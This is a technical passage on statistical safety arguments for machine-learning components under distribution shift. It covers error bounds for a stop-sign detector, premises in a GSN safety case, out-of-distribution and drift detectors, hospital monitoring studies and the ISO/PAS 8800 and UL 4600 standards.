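Kläs and colleagues estimate q from past vehicle locations, recorded images and the rate at which authorities have changed traffic signs. They say that statistics alone can rarely determine q, so experts have to choose a pessimistic value. They also let q rise with time, which can give the argument an expiry date. If the tested bound is 0.0012 and q starts at zero and rises by 0.0005 a year, the calculated miss rate reaches the target after about 19 months.

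But q reflects only use outside the scope, so it is zero in the wet, dark season of the earlier example. The formula then returns the tested bound, even though the miss rate rises to 0.22%, above the target. Kläs and colleagues include separate claims that the test inputs follow the distribution of inputs in the scope, which is a premise about P(x), and that the data give the correct outputs for those inputs, which is a premise about P(y|x). However, the only error in these premises that the researchers quantify is wrong labels.

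### Changed frequencies inside the scope

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adds the input frequencies missing from the contract that he and his colleagues proposed in 2019. For inputs that meet the contract's assumptions, the component must meet its guarantees with a high enough probability, where each input is weighted by how likely it is to occur in use. Burton says that nobody can know the distribution of these inputs perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving. Developers therefore use a measured failure rate instead, which gives every test input the same weight, and he advises them to choose test inputs that reflect the expected distribution.

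Dong and colleagues try to estimate the distribution. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

failure probability = Σ (share of use in cell i) × (failure probability in cell i).

The wet-season calculation has this form, with four large cells. Their method uses far more:

1. Make each cell smaller than the shortest distance between two labelled inputs with different correct outputs, so that one label should be correct for the whole cell.
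2. Estimate each cell's share of use by smoothing over a dataset.
3. Generate random inputs in each cell and count how often the component gets them wrong.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell, add up the products, and calculate the uncertainty of the total.

They state seven assumptions, including that the dataset represents the operational profile. This is the stationarity premise for P(x), and they say it may fail because developers often collect equal amounts of data for each class. To relax it, developers could reweight the data or build a new dataset, without needing labels, from the records of similar products. They could also re-estimate the profile during operation and watch for sudden changes. Another assumption, that every input in a cell has the same correct label, rules out a change in the labelling rule unless somebody relabels the cells.

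The method also assumes that the component's most common output is correct in cells that contain no data, so such a cell counts as error-free even if the component gets it entirely wrong. This may help explain why, on artificial data with 62,500 cells, the method estimated a failure probability of 0.49% although the ordinary test error was 1.80%. The reported upper bound is also about 0.49%, but the paper's formula gives that figure only if the printed variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is about 0.88%.

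Pictures have too many dimensions for such a grid. In an underwater-vehicle study, Dong and colleagues compressed each 256-by-256-pixel picture into eight numbers before estimating the profile. They list learning the profile from sparse data as an unsolved problem.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses larger cells that engineers can name, such as rain at night. It estimates how often each situation occurs separately from how often the component fails in it. When winter comes, developers only need to update the first set of estimates, provided the failure rate within each situation stays about the same. The method also multiplies separate estimates for rain, light and other conditions, which assumes the conditions are independent. In the wet-season table, 60% of pictures show rain and 70% show night, so multiplication gives 42% rainy nights, close to the actual 40%. The error would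 be larger in a place where it rains mostly at night.

### Two bounds

Without an estimate of the new frequencies, an author can still state how far they may move. Suppose that P(y|x) stays the same and that no input is more than W times as likely in use as in the test. By the importance-weighting formula,

error rate in use = Σ P_test(x) · w(x) · e(x) ≤ W · Σ P_test(x) · e(x) = W × error rate in the test.

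The inequality holds because no density ratio w(x) exceeds W and no error probability e(x) is negative. The error rate in use reaches this limit only if every error falls on inputs whose density ratio is W. The same proof works for the miss rate if both sums run over pictures of stop signs.

With a tested bound of 0.0015 and no use outside the scope, a target of 0.002 allows W to be at most 1.33, so no kind of picture may become more than a third more common. To allow W = 4, developers need a tested bound of 0.0005, or about 25 misses in 100,000 pictures.

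For any kind of shift, an author can use the total variation distance,

D = ½ Σ |P_use(x, y) − P_test(x, y)|.

Both distributions add up to 1, so the pairs (x, y) that become more likely gain as much probability as the others lose, and D is that amount. Now let F be the set of pairs on which the component fails. The failure probability changes by the sum of P_use(x, y) − P_test(x, y) over F. This sum is largest if F contains every pair that gained probability and none that lost any, and then it equals D. It is smallest in the opposite case, when it equals −D. Therefore

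|failure probability in use − failure probability in the test| ≤ D.

The table applies both bounds to three changes. For the season, it assumes that only the shares of the four conditions change.

| Change | Rate in the test | Rate in use | Limit from W | Limit from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, dark season | 0.10% | 0.22% | 0.40% (W = 4) | 30.1% (D = 30%) |
| New law changes the correct output for 2% of pictures | 1% | 3% | Does not apply | 3% (D = 2%) |
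| 0.05% of signs are outside the scope, and the component misses them all | 0.15% | 0.20% | Does not apply | 0.20% (D = 0.05%) |

The distance is almost useless for the season, because it allows for the component getting every picture that became more common wrong. For the law it gives the exact answer, because the component does get all the affected pictures wrong. Kläs and colleagues' bound is a slightly tighter version of the same limit for cases where a share q of use comes from outside the scope and the rest follows the test distribution.

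If the target is 0.002 and the tested bound is 0.0015, the distance D can be at most 0.0005. Even if the component never failed under the test distribution, D could be at most 0.002. Developers could hardly confirm such a small distance from data. They would need about 3.8 million independent pictures just to estimate the share of night pictures to within 0.0005 if that share is near one half, and D also includes every other difference between the pictures. The distance is more useful for changes whose extent somebody knows in advance, such as a law about a particular sign.

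### The stop-sign argument with its premises

The two approaches can be combined in one argument. Let c be the share of stop signs in use that lie outside the tested scope or that count as stop signs under a rule the annotators did not apply. Assume that the component misses all of these, and apply the bound with W to the rest:

miss rate in use ≤ W · p · (1 − c) + c.

The fragment below uses a target per hour to bring in class shares. It multiplies the miss rate by s, the number of stop signs a car meets in an hour. All the numbers are invented, and each sign counts as one picture.

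| Element | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Until the end of 2027, cars sold in Germany miss on average at most 2 stop signs per 1,000 hours of driving | |
| Context C1 | The tested scope is public roads in Germany, under the sign rules in force on 1 January 2027 | G1 |
| Strategy S1 | Calculate misses per hour as at most s × [W · p · (1 − c) + c] | G1 |
| Justification J1 | Proof of the bound | S1 |
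| Goal G2: test result | In each quarter of the year, the miss rate on the test distribution is at most p = 0.1% | S1 |
| Solution Sn1 | Reports of four tests, each on 100,000 stop signs, and an audit of their labels | G2 |
| Goal G3: inputs | No combination of weather and light is more than W = 1.5 times as common among stop signs in use as in that quarter's test | S1 |
| Goal G4: class shares | Cars meet on average at most s = 1 stop sign per hour | S1 |
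| Goal G5: labelling rule | At most c = 0.05% of stop signs in use are outside the tested scope or rules | S1 |
| Assumption A1 | Within each combination of weather and light, the miss rate in use is no higher than in the test | S1 |

The calculation gives 1 × (1.5 × 0.001 × 0.9995 + 0.0005), or just under 0.002 misses per hour, which meets the target. If the label audit finds that 0.02% of labels may be wrong, each test has to support a bound of 0.08%, which allows about 48 misses. With 0.1% wrong labels, as in the example from Kläs and colleagues, even a perfect test result would not be enough.

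The premises about inputs, class shares and the labelling rule are stated as goals rather than assumptions, because an assumption in GSN needs no evidence. Their wording leaves out how developers will support and check them; the next table adds this.

| | G3: inputs | G4: class shares | G5: labelling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | Shares of weather and light at stop signs in each quarter of 2026 | Stop signs per hour on the routes driven in 2026 | Stop signs met in 2026, classified by the annotators' written rules |
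| Tolerance | 1.5 times the reference share | 1 sign per hour | 0.05% of signs |
| Supporting evidence | Ten years of weather records, combined with the fleet's routes | Road authorities' sign inventories and fleet routes | Planned changes in the law, past redesigns and records of trips abroad |
| Monitor | Weather and light each time a car passes a mapped sign | Mapped signs passed per hour | Legal notices, car locations and a relabelled sample of old pictures |
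| Expiry | After 12 months, or when the camera or the fleet's routes change | After 12 months, or when sales begin in a new region | After 12 months, or on the day a new sign rule takes effect |
| Response | Reweight the test result, and restrict driving in the affected conditions if it fails | Recalculate misses per hour, and restrict routes if necessary | Require drivers to take over at affected signs until developers have relabelled the pictures and repeated the test |

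The monitors for inputs and class shares need a map or another independent record of where the signs are, because the component's own detections would leave out any signs it misses.

A system can breach a tolerance and still meet its target. Suppose the tested miss rate is at most 0.25% on rainy nights and 0.05% otherwise. Rainy nights make up 20% of the autumn reference distribution, so the overall rate is at most 0.09%. An unusually wet autumn raises their share to 36%, 1.8 times the reference share. The bound with W, plus the 0.05% for G5, gives 0.21%, slightly above the target. But reweighting the two conditions gives a miss rate of 0.12%, or 0.17% with the same addition, so the car can keep driving.

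Under the new law in the earlier example, 2 of every 12 stop signs are of the new kind. This would raise c to about 17%, more than 300 times its tolerance, so the developers would have to prepare their response before the law took effect.

A1 is the weakest part of the fragment. Even if the weather and light stayed within their tolerances, cars might meet more half-hidden signs, which could raise the miss rate within a condition. An author can test A1 with labelled pictures from the road, but would need about 3,000 signs without a miss for each condition to be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. An author who already has such evidence should make A1 a goal as well.

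### Objections to explicit premises

Some engineers may object that an open environment has no definable distribution, because road users change their habits and a list of conditions can't include those nobody has thought of. Burton and Herd (2023) take this problem seriously in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, where they adapt a four-level scale of uncertainty. The lower two levels concern chance variation and how precisely a probability is known, which a confidence interval can express. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and valid, and the fourth whether people understand what produces the outcomes. The binomial bound on the stop-sign component deals only with the lower two levels, while a stationarity premise belongs mostly to the upper two.

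Burton and Herd respond by simplifying the environment or the task. A developer who can't define every kind of pedestrian could require the system to detect all obstacles, human or not. A manufacturer could restrict the car to mapped routes where the stop signs are already known. If the distribution is still unclear, the author should withdraw the claimed failure rate in use, because a failure rate has no definite value without a distribution. The objection therefore applies to the failure rate itself, and omitting the premise does not answer it.

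The fragment also needs only limits on a few shares, plus A1 for everything else, rather than the whole distribution of pictures. This makes the task manageable, but most of the doubt about what nobody has thought of is then doubt about whether A1 holds.

Another fair objection is that the tolerances are guesses. The value of q came partly from expert judgement, and the data do not show that W should be 1.5. But an author who cites a test result without any tolerance has in effect chosen W = 1 and c = 0, the most optimistic values possible if the deployment distribution is supposed to match the test distribution. Stating the numbers also shows how much each one matters. If c in the fragment were 0.10% instead of 0.05%, the tested bound would have to fall from 0.10% to 0.067%, and if c were 0.20%, no test result could meet the target.

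Readers may mistake a guess with two decimal places for a measurement. Burton and Herd make a similar criticism of methods that calculate one confidence score for a whole safety argument, because the input values are themselves uncertain and partly subjective. An author can reduce this danger by giving a range for each tolerance and repeating the calculation at the pessimistic end. If the target holds only at the optimistic end, the argument hasn't established it.

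A premise can also depend on further premises. The limit on rainy nights depends on weather records, whose use depends on the climate staying similar, and so on. Burton and Herd acknowledge that doubts about evidence could in theory continue without end. A long list of premises is a practical problem too, because an assessor who is 95% sure of each of ten independent premises should be only about 60% sure that all ten hold.

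That low figure applies to the argument whether or not anyone lists the premises. Still, a safety case that listed hundreds of them would be unreadable, and reviewers might miss the important ones. An author can leave a premise undeveloped if, by this calculation, even its worst plausible failure would use up only a small part of the margin. For the others, Burton and Herd use a method that marks points in the main argument and attaches a separate confidence argument to each. The confidence argument has to give grounds for the assertion made at that point, identify the remaining doubts and show that they are too small to cause concern. This keeps the main diagram short, and a reviewer can still find the support for W = 1.5.

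### Updating the case during operation

Guesses matter less if the manufacturer can correct them with data from the road. Burton and Herd propose repeating the assurance process whenever operating the system reveals something new. The manufacturer could relax its restrictions if the evidence is good, but if an assumption fails, it might have to restrict the system or take it out of service until it has a new safety argument.

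Several proposals from 2026 describe how to state these premises. Herd and colleagues suggest running a component in shadow mode, where its outputs don't affect the vehicle, and recording its successes and failures by situation. If the system is 70% sure it was raining when a failure occurred, 0.7 of the failure counts under rain and 0.3 under dry conditions. Each situation also has an uncertainty value, which for two outcomes is usually 2 / (n + 2) after n observations. This reveals gaps, since a situation nobody has observed keeps the maximum value of 1. But a low value does not establish a low failure rate. After 1,000 observations the value is about 0.002, yet detecting 1,000 signs without a miss is not enough to show a miss rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence.

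*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* attaches indicators to individual claims in a GSN argument. Its example is a component that detects traffic cones. For each frame, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the component missed and records a violation if the share is above a threshold. Confidence in the claim rises gradually without violations and drops immediately after one. This is deliberately more cautious than a standard statistical update, in which a single violation among thousands of good frames would change little.

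The starting confidence in that example is harder to justify. The component found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in the test, or 95.66%, and the method converts this into a belief of about 0.956 in the claim about its performance. But if the requirement were to find 99% of cones, the same test would be strong evidence that the component failed to meet it. The monitor also gets the cone positions from the simulator. On a real road, somebody would have to label the frames first, or the monitor would need another reliable source for the positions.

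The case also needs revising when the component is updated. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a pattern for systems that developers keep retraining or connecting to new tools. It calls for a versioned scope, alert thresholds, indicators linked to claims, and dated evidence with a link to earlier versions. In the stop-sign argument, a new version of the component would invalidate G2 even if the roads hadn't changed, while G4 could stay as it was.

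Some projects have connected monitoring to the safety argument. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive system that combines a GSN safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. It also describes a proposal in which a change in operating conditions triggers new evidence and a new safety evaluation.

A car may need to respond to a failed assumption long before anyone has revised a document. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes contracts that state assumptions about sensors, operating conditions and distribution shift, with monitors that check them while the system runs. When an assumption fails, a simpler controller with verified safety properties takes over, for example by braking or limiting the car's speed. According to the paper, monitors cannot check every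 property, because some depend on information that is unavailable during operation. The stop-sign component's monitors cannot detect a change in the law, for example, so the manufacturer needs someone to follow the legislation and tell the developers before a new rule takes effect.

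## Runtime detection of unfamiliar inputs as evidence

Assumption A1 in the stop-sign argument covers every unlisted change, from half-hidden signs to a scratched lens. Developers often try to support such an assumption with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags inputs unlike those used to develop or test the component.

1. The detector has been quiet since the cars entered service.
2. If conditions had changed enough to raise the miss rate, the detector would probably have raised an alarm.
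3. Therefore the conditions of the test probably still hold, and so does the tested miss rate.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which has several parts. The change must affect what the detector measures by enough to cross its threshold. The detector must also receive enough inputs and work as well on the road as it did in its own test.

The strength of a month without alarms as evidence against a harmful change depends on how many such changes the detector would catch. Suppose developers put the chance of a harmful change in the past month at 20%, and the detector gives a false alarm in 5% of months with no harmful change. If it catches 95% of harmful changes, a month without an alarm lowers that chance to about 1%. If it catches half of them, the chance falls only to about 12%. If any harmful change would be pure concept shift, a detector without labels is equally likely to raise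 an alarm whether or not the change has happened, so the chance stays at 20%.

### Single inputs and windows of inputs

Some detectors test one input at a time, while others compare a window of recent inputs with a reference sample. A common score for single inputs is the Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the features that the component computes just before its output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines this score in detail.

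1. Run the component on its training pictures and record the features of each picture.
2. Calculate the average features μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages.
3. For a new picture with features f, calculate (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) for each class, and keep the smallest result as the score.
4. Flag the picture if its score exceeds a threshold, for example the one that 5% of familiar pictures exceed.

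The matrix Σ scales each difference by the normal variation. If the features are uncorrelated, a feature 3 units from its average adds 9 to the score when its standard deviation is 1, but only 1 when its standard deviation is 3. An even simpler detector flags any picture for which the component's highest class probability is low.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, use a permutation test to compare windows of chest X-rays.

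1. Take 200 reference images and 200 recent ones.
2. Calculate a statistic that measures how much the two groups differ, such as the distance between their average features.
3. Pool the 400 images, divide them at random into two new groups of 200, and calculate the statistic again. Do this 999 times.
4. Count the random divisions, b, whose statistic is at least as large as the original one. The p-value is (1 + b)/1,000.
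5. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at or below a chosen limit, such as 0.05.

If nothing has changed, the original division is equivalent to the random ones, so the test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. That limit applies only to a single test, and a monitor that runs 30 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Hospitals can borrow control charts from manufacturing. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes these charts as a way to keep false alarms below a chosen rate while minimising the delay before a real alarm.

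### Outside the domain and outside the model

An input can be unfamiliar in more than one sense. Hodge and colleagues give three examples for a car developed for the European market:

- A Chinese traffic sign is outside the operational design domain.
- A rare European sign is inside the domain, but there may be too few training pictures of it for the model to learn it.
- Another European sign may be well represented in the training data, but the model has failed to learn it because of how the developers set up the training.

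A detector that measures distance from the training data is likely to flag the Chinese sign and may flag the rare one. It is unlikely to flag the sign that the model failed to learn, because that sign looks like the training pictures of it. Errors on that sign still count towards the tested miss rate if the test set includes it.

Hodge and colleagues also divide detectors into filters, which are part of the model, and wrappers, which are separate algorithms placed around it. Filters need less computing, but their performance is closely tied to the model's. Wrappers can provide an independent check, although developers often have to build them for a particular model.

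A detector that runs as a separate algorithm may still fail together with the component it monitors, so a safety argument can't assume that the two are independent. Hodge and colleagues class the Mahalanobis score as a wrapper, but it uses the component's own features. Li and colleagues trained a network only on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the score could tell pictures of dogs from the familiar classes. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave them similar features. In the same way, a stop-sign component that gives a new kind of sign the same features as an old one could misread the sign without its detector flagging it.

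### The arithmetic of rare inputs

Suppose 1% of a car's inputs are unfamiliar, and its detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. The table applies these rates to 100,000 inputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Familiar | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,900 alarms (16%) are correct, but the detector reduces the share of inputs that are unfamiliar and unflagged from 1% to 0.05%. If the car responds safely to every alarm, an author can use the 0.05% figure when calculating the effect of inputs outside the tested scope.

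But the car also has to respond to 4,950 familiar inputs. At ten pictures a second, this detector would give a false alarm about every two seconds. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more unfamiliar inputs through. If it cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 60%, about 86% of alarms would be correct, but the unfamiliar inputs that pass would rise to 0.4% of the total.

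These numbers also complicate premise 1, because the detector flags 5% of inputs even when all of them are familiar. It flags 5.9% when 1% are unfamiliar, so "quiet" can only mean that the alarm rate stays near 5%. To have a 95% chance of detecting the rise, and a 5% chance of wrongly reporting one, developers need about 6,900 independent inputs. A few minutes of video would not be enough, because successive pictures from one drive are far from independent.

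### Changes that leave a detector quiet

A detector that scores one input at a time gives a picture the same score no matter how common that kind of picture has become. In the wet, dark season of the earlier example, rainy nights rise from 10% to 40% of the pictures that contain a stop sign, but each one still looks like the rainy nights in the training data. If the detector flags 5% of pictures in every condition, its alarm rate stays at 5% while the miss rate for stop signs more than doubles.

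A detector's alarm rate could rise because rainy nights became more common, if it gives more false alarms on them. If it gave false alarms on 8% of rainy-night inputs and 4.7% of other inputs, its overall alarm rate would rise from 5% to 6% when rainy nights went from about 9% to 39% of inputs. Developers could easily conclude that about 1% of the inputs were unfamiliar, when none were.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) describe a realistic medical case in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. Developers build an algorithm on images of varied quality, but the hospitals that use it mostly have poorer images. No single image has to be unusual, but a window test can still detect the change because it compares proportions. This is why Koch and colleagues studied shift detectors for monitoring products already on the market.

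The table shows, for each type of shift, what can be ruled out when the detector raises no alarm. "Outputs" includes the component's scores as well as its decisions.

| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-input detector | Can flag new kinds of input, but not new proportions of familiar ones | Misses it if every class still looks familiar | Misses it unless unfamiliar inputs come with it |
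| Window test on inputs or features | Can detect new kinds and new proportions, given enough inputs and suitable features | Can detect it if the classes look different, but cannot confirm the type | Misses it if the inputs stay the same |
| Window test on outputs | Can detect it only if it changes the outputs | Can detect it if the component separates the classes | Misses it if the inputs stay the same |

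Much of this follows Weimer's lecture slides, *Dataset Shifts in Autonomous Systems* (2019). He notes that detecting label shift from inputs requires the extra assumption that a change in class shares also changes the inputs.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes a separate hypothesis test for each type of shift. This is a sensible way to organise monitoring, but unlabelled inputs alone can't confirm which type has occurred, as in the earlier pneumonia example.

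### Alarms without harm

Window tests are more sensitive, but they also respond to harmless changes. Hodge and colleagues describe a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Neural networks often become very uncertain when the ceilings are black, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions.

Badea and colleagues created a change that was certain to be harmless. The last layer of a network multiplies its features by a matrix of weights, so some changes to the features cancel out and don't affect the outputs. The researchers added such changes, in three sizes, to the features that two chest X-ray networks computed for 2,000 images. The outputs stayed the same to within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A window test on the features raised an alarm in all six cases, and the same test on the outputs raised none.

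The researchers altered the features directly, not the images, so a real scanner might never produce exactly these changes. But the result shows that a valid test can raise a correct alarm even when performance has not dropped.

They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes of brightness. The test on features raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%. To see which signals predicted harm, they measured the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Three signals based on the networks' outputs predicted this rise better than simple baselines did, but neither feature-based signal did better than predicting the average harm in the training data. A feature-based signal ranked best at predicting losses of AUROC and F1 score. Developers therefore need to decide which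 kind of harm matters before they choose what to monitor.

Both networks had scored below the study's minimum AUROC of 0.75 on this dataset, so the results are better evidence about monitors than about how well such networks read X-rays. Two newer networks gave similar results. The test on features detected 57 of 60 image changes and all six harmless ones, while the test on outputs detected none of the harmless ones.

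### Drift monitoring in hospitals

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a real rather than simulated change. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, before and after COVID-19 arrived, and a classifier for 14 findings. A window test that combined the images with the classifier's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay, while the classifier's average AUROC barely changed.

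A stable AUROC does not establish that the change was harmless. AUROC does not depend on class shares, so predictive values could have changed, and an average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one of them. When the researchers artificially raised the share of patients from particular hospital sites, the aggregate measures changed by less than 3%. The scores for individual findings were more likely to reveal the shift.

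The monitor's sensitivity also depended on who the new patients were. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered the combined test, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. In another experiment, they raised the share of male patients. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected a 40% increase, but with 500 images its p-value never fell below 0.1 for any increase they tried. A clinic that takes 100 X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000, and the test's failure to detect a shift in the first 500 would be very weak evidence that none had occurred.

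Kore and colleagues recommend measuring performance again when the detector raises an alarm. This requires alarms to be worth investigating but, unlike the safety argument, doesn't require the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong.

An alarm can also help investigators find a cause much sooner than performance figures would. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, that uses 48 features to predict which chronic patients will need hospital care within a year. In mid-2023 a monitor detected a shift in one feature, the patient's latest result on a blood test for lactate dehydrogenase. Investigators traced the shift to a new test kit that Clalit had introduced in March. Complete outcomes for patients tested in March would not have been available until the following March.

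If the two kits give different readings for the same blood, they probably use different scales, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and Clalit should convert the new readings to the old scale instead of reweighting. The alarm showed which feature had shifted but not which response was right, so Clalit's staff still had to find the cause.

### A monitor for safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a window monitor on safety classifiers, which score the prompts people send to a language model so that the system can block harmful ones. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two samples. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the latest ones lie below 0.2, the statistic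 is at least 0.3.

The experiment covered four classifiers, five kinds of shifted prompt and two window lengths, with 20 repetitions of each combination, for a total of 800 runs. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 shifted ones. To allow for repeated testing, Leong recorded the highest statistic in each of 50 streams without a shift and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

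The monitor raised an alarm in every run, but sometimes before the shift began. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm came at or after the start of the shift and a matching stream without a shift triggered no alarm. With the shorter window, the average delay in those runs was about 40 prompts. The false-alarm rate was between 2.0% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier, but the streams used to measure it overlapped with those used to set the threshold.

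These were large changes. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the shifted ones were harmful, so the monitor was partly detecting a change in class proportions. Leong states that the experiment did not measure loss of accuracy. In a simulation of smaller changes for one classifier, the monitor reached a detection rate of at least 80% only when shifted prompts made up 20% of the stream. A method that accumulates small deviations detected a share of 4% after about 930 prompts. But its false-alarm rate on mixed harmless prompts was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong does not claim that it is reliable on such prompts.

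The recalibration result matters most for safety arguments. Leong set one classifier's threshold on harmless prompts from a single source, then added harmless prompts from other sources to the traffic, such as code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of this traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Recalibrating a monitor on a new reference sample solves the problem of false alarms, but the absence of alarms then suggests that inputs resemble the new sample rather than the original one. If the new sample already contains a harmful shift, the recalibrated monitor will treat that shift as normal. Developers who recalibrate therefore need labels for the new sample to check that the old failure rate still holds on it.

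Leong also tried importance weighting after an alarm, to correct sets of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. For three of the four classifiers, the model that estimated the density ratios separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, and every old prompt received the minimum permitted weight. The effective sample size was then close to its maximum of 300, but only because the weighting had almost no effect. Reducing the features to 32 numbers helped. For one classifier and one kind of shift, the share of sets that contained the right label rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. However, the old prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so this was not a test of pure covariate shift.

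### How benchmarks rank detectors

Researchers usually compare single-input detectors by mixing a familiar dataset with unfamiliar ones they choose themselves. They call an unfamiliar dataset "near" if it resembles the familiar one and "far" if it doesn't. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses OpenOOD, a standard collection of such tests, to compare its method with 22 others. The comparison covers four network architectures and familiar datasets ranging from CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, to ImageNet-1k, which has a thousand. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers and a public leaderboard.

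Detector rankings depend on which unfamiliar data the researchers choose. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that some simple scores based on the network's outputs do well on near data and poorly on far data, while the Mahalanobis distance does poorly on near data. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) found similar specialisation in marine monitoring. The Residual method was excellent on far data but limited on near data, while several others, including one based on an energy score, had the opposite strengths. An author who cites only an average over such tests omits the most important information about the detector, which is how well it does on the kind of change the system is likely to meet.

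*RankOOD* (2025) compares 34 methods and ranks its own method second on near data, averaged over its benchmarks. The only method ahead of it used examples of unfamiliar data during training. Hodge and colleagues cite a related result, in which a model trained on images and text detected near data with over 90% accuracy after researchers gave it the names of the unfamiliar classes. Both results show that knowing in advance what will be unfamiliar helps a great deal, but a car's developers know this only for changes they can foresee.

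Li and colleagues measured how much knowing the unfamiliar images in advance improves detection with the Mahalanobis score. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet-1k and kept only the combinations of features that best separated the familiar images from a particular unfamiliar set. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the best 32 combinations for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on two others, pictures of textures and of wildlife. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, but even it couldn't completely separate the hardest unfamiliar sets from the familiar images.

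### Testing the detector

The 95% detection rate in the alarm example has the same weakness as the component's miss rate. Developers measure it on unfamiliar inputs they chose, and it applies on the road only if the unfamiliar inputs there are about as easy to detect. This stationarity premise for the detector is harder to support than the original one, because nobody can draw a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. A second detector could check whether inputs resemble those in the first detector's test, but it would need its own test.

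The false-alarm rate is easier to establish because developers have plenty of familiar inputs, although Leong's mixed prompts show that these inputs must be representative too. Window tests avoid part of the problem because developers can set the threshold without any examples of a shift. Some of these tests can, in principle, detect any change in the distribution they compare, given enough inputs. But the number needed depends on the change, so a claim that 500 images would have revealed a harmful change still rests on examples of harmful changes.

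An author can stop the regress by claiming less. Developers can name particular changes, such as fog, a dirty lens or French road signs, and measure the detection rate for each on realistic examples. For anything they haven't named, the author gives the detector no credit. Suppose the 1% of unfamiliar inputs consists of 0.8% from named causes, which the detector catches 95% of the time, and 0.2% from unnamed ones. The share that the author must assume will pass is then

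0.8% × 0.05 + 0.2% = 0.24%,

almost five times the 0.05% in the original calculation. The 0.2% is still a judgement, like the probability of use outside the scope, but a reviewer can see it and repeat the calculation with a higher value.

Labelled samples from the road provide evidence that doesn't depend on the detector. If developers label a random sample of the inputs that the detector did not flag, they can measure the component's failure rate on such inputs, including any affected by a concept shift. The detector is then needed to warn of the named changes that occur between one labelled sample and the next.

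## What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 require

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole self-driving vehicle. Both industry standards call for developers to keep checking a safety argument after deployment. Developers are expected to justify their data and collect evidence from the field, but they decide for themselves how far operating conditions may differ from test conditions.

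### Status and scope

ISO published the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It applies to AI in the electronic systems of mass-produced road vehicles and focuses on machine learning. ISO now lists it as "to be revised". In March 2026, ISO abandoned a proposal for a second part containing general requirements. Work on a technical report on how to apply the document began in June, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute.

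UL 4600, published by the American standards body UL Standards & Engagement, covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The current, third edition dates from March 2023 and added lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US consumer safety regulator, announced an April 2026 committee meeting on proposed changes to the standard, including an annex with an example safety case.

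Neither document binds anyone by itself. A manufacturer can adopt them voluntarily or accept them in a contract, and UL (2023) expects standards for particular products to refer to UL 4600 or require it. Manufacturers don't have to hire UL or any other outside assessor, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*.

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 both cover driverless cars. UL 4600 does not cover how well a human driver supervises a vehicle, so a safety argument for a driver-assistance system cannot rely on UL 4600 alone.

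### Relation to ISO 21448

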